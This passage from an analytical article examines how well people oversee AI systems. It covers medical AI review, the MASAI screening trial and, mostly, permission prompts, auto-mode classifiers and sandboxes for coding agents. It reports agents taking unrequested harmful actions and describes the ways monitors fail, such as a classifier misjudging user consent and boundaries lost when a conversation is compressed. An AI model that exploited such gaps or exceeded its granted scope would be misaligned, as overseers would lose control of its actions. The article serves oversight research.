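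Several features made these errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet evaluated the AI prospectively. After each recommendation, the researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop it, which is a much more direct prompt to check the output than a sentence on a label.

The doctors also said they would stop 29 percent of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one they stopped. Stopping a safe recommendation may do little harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good, but it reduces the benefit of the AI. Doctors might also tire of checking when nearly every recommendation is safe, as can happen with hospital alarms.

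### The Swedish screening trial

Clinicians with AI can outperform clinicians without it, and the best evidence comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

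Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. Slightly fewer cancers were found between screenings with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women), although that difference could be due to chance. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

The trial fixed the workflow in advance. The AI's assessment of each mammogram determined how many radiologists read it, regardless of how busy they were or how much they trusted the software. The result therefore supports that arrangement, but it is weaker evidence for a label that lets each user decide when to consult the software, even though the trial used an earlier version of Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

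A better average also doesn't show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose that the AI marks 85 of 100 cancers and misses the other 15. In the table, the detection rates for cancers the AI misses come from Taib and colleagues' study. The other figures are invented to give totals close to those in the Swedish trial.

| Cancers | Number | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
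| Marked by the AI | 85 | 63 (74%) | 75 (88%) |
| Missed by the AI | 15 | 11 (71%) | 6 (39%) |
| All | 100 | 74 | 81 |

Screening finds seven more cancers even though radiologists find five fewer of the cancers the AI missed. The trial doesn't show whether this happened in Sweden. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

In some other tasks, human review seems to have made results less accurate than the AI's own. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the people using it 81 percent. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap with GPT-4, which is now well out of date. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76 percent for doctors with the model, 74 percent for doctors without it and 92 percent for the model alone.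 Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

A hospital could reasonably decide to use an accurate AI system even if its doctors catch few of the system's errors, because patients would still be better off on average. But it could not rely on those doctors to protect patients if the system got worse. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was because each saw only one patient's alert at a time.

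Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and AI developers are better placed to detect such failures, because they can track results across many patients. A screening programme could also test its radiologists by slipping in old mammograms of cancers that the software had missed.

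## Coding agents that ask for approval

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands on a computer. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a fault in a payment page, and the agent works through it in steps, using the result of each to choose the next. The programmer supervising it may face hundreds of decisions in an afternoon, whereas a doctor who checks a drafted reply makes one decision about one text.

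### How a permission prompt works

When the agent proposes a step that needs permission, the software pauses and displays the command or file change, and the agent cannot carry it out unless the user allows it. This can prevent harm that a review of the finished code would miss. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that running a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose passwords, without leaving any trace in the code.

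Writing software is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act, but the roles are the same. The agent's maker is the provider, the programmer's employer is the deployer, and the programmer is the overseer.

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, the agent Wu and colleagues' respondents used most. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." It also advises them to verify changes to critical files and run scripts in a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the real one.

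Users can reduce the number of approval prompts. In Claude Code, they can write a rule that always allows a certain command, let the agent edit project files without asking, or switch to a bypass mode that skips nearly every prompt. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, offers similar options, including a policy of never asking for approval.

Many people use these settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule allowing some commands. Many of these rules allowed any command starting with the name of a programming language, such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action.

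### Two readings of a high approval rate

Users approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93 percent in March 2026, and by August the company's figure was 97 percent. Perhaps people have grown so used to the prompts that they click without reading, or perhaps most requests are harmless steps towards something the user wants and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

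OpenAI's figures make the second explanation plausible. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate AI agent that judges Codex's requests. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 would have required the user's approval, and the reviewing agent refused seven of those, or about 1 percent. If that is roughly the right share to refuse, a perfectly attentive user would approve about 99 percent of requests. Claude Code's users refuse 3 percent, so they appear stricter than the reviewing agent. The comparison is rough because the two products require approval for different actions, and people also refuse harmless commands when they want a different approach.

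Anthropic leans towards inattention as the explanation for the high approval rate. It points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they evidently don't approve everything. But a plan gives users more to object to, and rejecting one may just be a request for a revision. The approval rate itself is stronger evidence, because many users have already switched off prompts for commands they consider safe. The remaining prompts should be riskier than average, yet users still approve 97 percent of them.

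The overall approval rate cannot show whether users review commands carefully, but separate rates for each level of risk could. Attentive users would approve far fewer dangerous commands than harmless ones. Response times would also help, since nobody can evaluate a long command in half a second. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work, so the quickest way to get this data is to insert some as tests.

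### A planted command

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect on the computer. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

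This is good evidence of inattention, though it probably overstates the problem. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have felt as safe as participants in the laboratory studies of browser warnings. Testers who clicked quickly would have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published the result while announcing that software would replace most of the prompts.

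People did much better in an experiment with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked these seven 59.6 percent of the time. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome and most of these participants allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68 percent.

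More than a third of Yan's prompts were for unwanted actions, which frequently reminded participants to pay attention. The prompts also described each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money, whereas a programmer usually sees a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. Of the 290 reports about agents and files it examined, 31 involved prompts that did not tell users enough to decide, and 80 involved actions that users had allowed without any prompt.

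### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Almost half (47.7 percent) said they read them carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits favorably, so practitioners are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

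However, 76.6 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they could be approving most requests overall while still taking reasonable care where it is most needed. Anthropic's test gives some reason to doubt this, since its planted command was clearly dangerous.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not seem to be more careful than others when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

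Knowing about the danger did not make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported taking less care than other developers with six of the seven types of action. A provider therefore probably won't reduce careless approvals much by describing more incidents in its manual.

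Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines, were less likely to approve destructive commands and requests for sensitive files. Perhaps having something concrete to check helps, or perhaps careful developers tend both to inspect diffs and to reject risky requests.

### From approving steps to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer steps in advance and interrupt more often. Blockchain News reports figures from a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 percent. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent in response to a message.)

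This could be a sensible change in method, with users watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (study text reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026) cautions that part of the shift may just be users changing a default they never liked. People who get poor results from the agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

Developers interrupt coding agents mostly to correct the work rather than to prevent damage. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers gave the agent's misunderstanding of the task as a reason for stepping in, while 34 percent named a risky or destructive command. A user who interrupts often may judge code very well and still miss a command that deletes a database.

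### How long careful review would take

Agents can now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose one such task takes an agent 2,000 actions over four hours. At the 7.2 percent rate in OpenAI's snapshot, the user would get 144 approval requests.

Those prompts come from an agent in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely but must ask permission to act outside. According to learn-anthropic, a site that summarises Anthropic's publications, sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent in internal tests. If sandboxing had the same effect here, the task would produce 900 prompts without it. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, and reviewing a technical command could easily take thirty.

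| Arrangement | Prompts | Time at 8 seconds each | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 900 | 2 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Prompts only at the edge of the sandbox | 144 | 19 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Automatic review, with a person asked only when the agent is stuck | Fewer than 1 | Seconds | Under a minute |

Without a sandbox, careful review would take almost as long as doing the job by hand. With one, it would take 72 minutes, but the programmer would have to answer 144 prompts over four hours, or one every 100 seconds. Only one or two would deserve a refusal, so, like a nurse with a bedside monitor, she would have to stay alert for rare events.

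She may also be supervising several agents. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions at once and checking in when needed. Four agents would require 4.8 hours of careful review in four hours of work, more than one person can do.

### Limits, plans and fewer prompts

Limiting what the agent can reach protects users who are not paying attention. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's default settings, which turn off network access and usually confine the agent to the current project's folder. Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The drawback is that someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs, and useful work often requires internet access.

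Another approach is to ask for approval only before steps that are hard to undo. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents edit files in the user's work folders without asking. They always need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, partly because a change there could alter their own permissions. They also need approval to submit a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The provider of the CV-ranking tool could similarly let it sort applications freely but require a person to decide before any rejection letter goes out.

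Users can also approve a plan before the agent changes anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes an approach, which the user can edit, accept or replace by asking for another. Reviewing one plan can replace dozens of separate decisions, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people engage with the plans. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of nearly two million actions by coding agents, also indicates that users often interrupt when the agent moves from planning to execution. But users who approve a plan still don't know which commands the agent will run.

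Letting users set their own rules worked less well. Yan asked 35 participants to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40 percent of unwanted actions, compared with 59.6 percent among people who reviewed every action individually, and they did not reliably save time. Having set the rules may have made them feel protected. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the group may have differed from the others from the start.

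### Software as the reviewer

Both companies now offer automatic review of the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without review, since users can undo those edits. A second AI model examines most other actions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders anything that check flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

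Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the default on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by its own staff | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not tested |
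| OpenAI, artificial cases of agents exceeding their task | 9.7% | Not tested |

The 17 percent figure is the most realistic but also the least precise, because it is based on about nine misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

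The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers caught only six of those it missed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would therefore have stopped 943. A person who read carefully could catch far more. Anthropic wrote in March that for people who already check every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

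Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. An AI model also graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how common harm is among all sessions.

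Automatic review can also leave users unsure who is overseeing the agent. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found that most products offered either frequent prompts or automatic decisions that users could barely inspect or control. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, an action marked "Needs approval" sometimes went ahead after an AI approved it, without notice to the user.

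### Settings that the employer fixes

When a programmer gives Claude Code an instruction such as "don't push", its classifier treats the message as a boundary and blocks matching actions. But the boundary can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation and removes that message. Anthropic recommends in its documentation that anyone who needs "a hard guarantee" use a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode.

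Employers can set such limits for all their users. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. In *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI says it requires its own staff to keep Codex in a sandbox, where the agent may contact listed sites and needs approval to contact unfamiliar ones. Administrators of Claude Code can disable bypass mode or auto mode, or require a person's approval before the agent publishes code.

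These settings give the deployer more control than a written policy would, because an employer that disables bypass mode does not have to trust each programmer to avoid it. The settings can also spread a bad decision quickly. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees at once, so a mistake in its list of trusted systems could affect every one of them.

An employer that replaces approval prompts with automatic review also needs a way to find out what the software let through. Reading the finished code will not reveal that an agent copied a password, and 69 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. Only 20 percent said they logged or audited agents' actions. An employer could have someone examine a sample of the approved actions every week and give that person enough time to work out what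 each command did.
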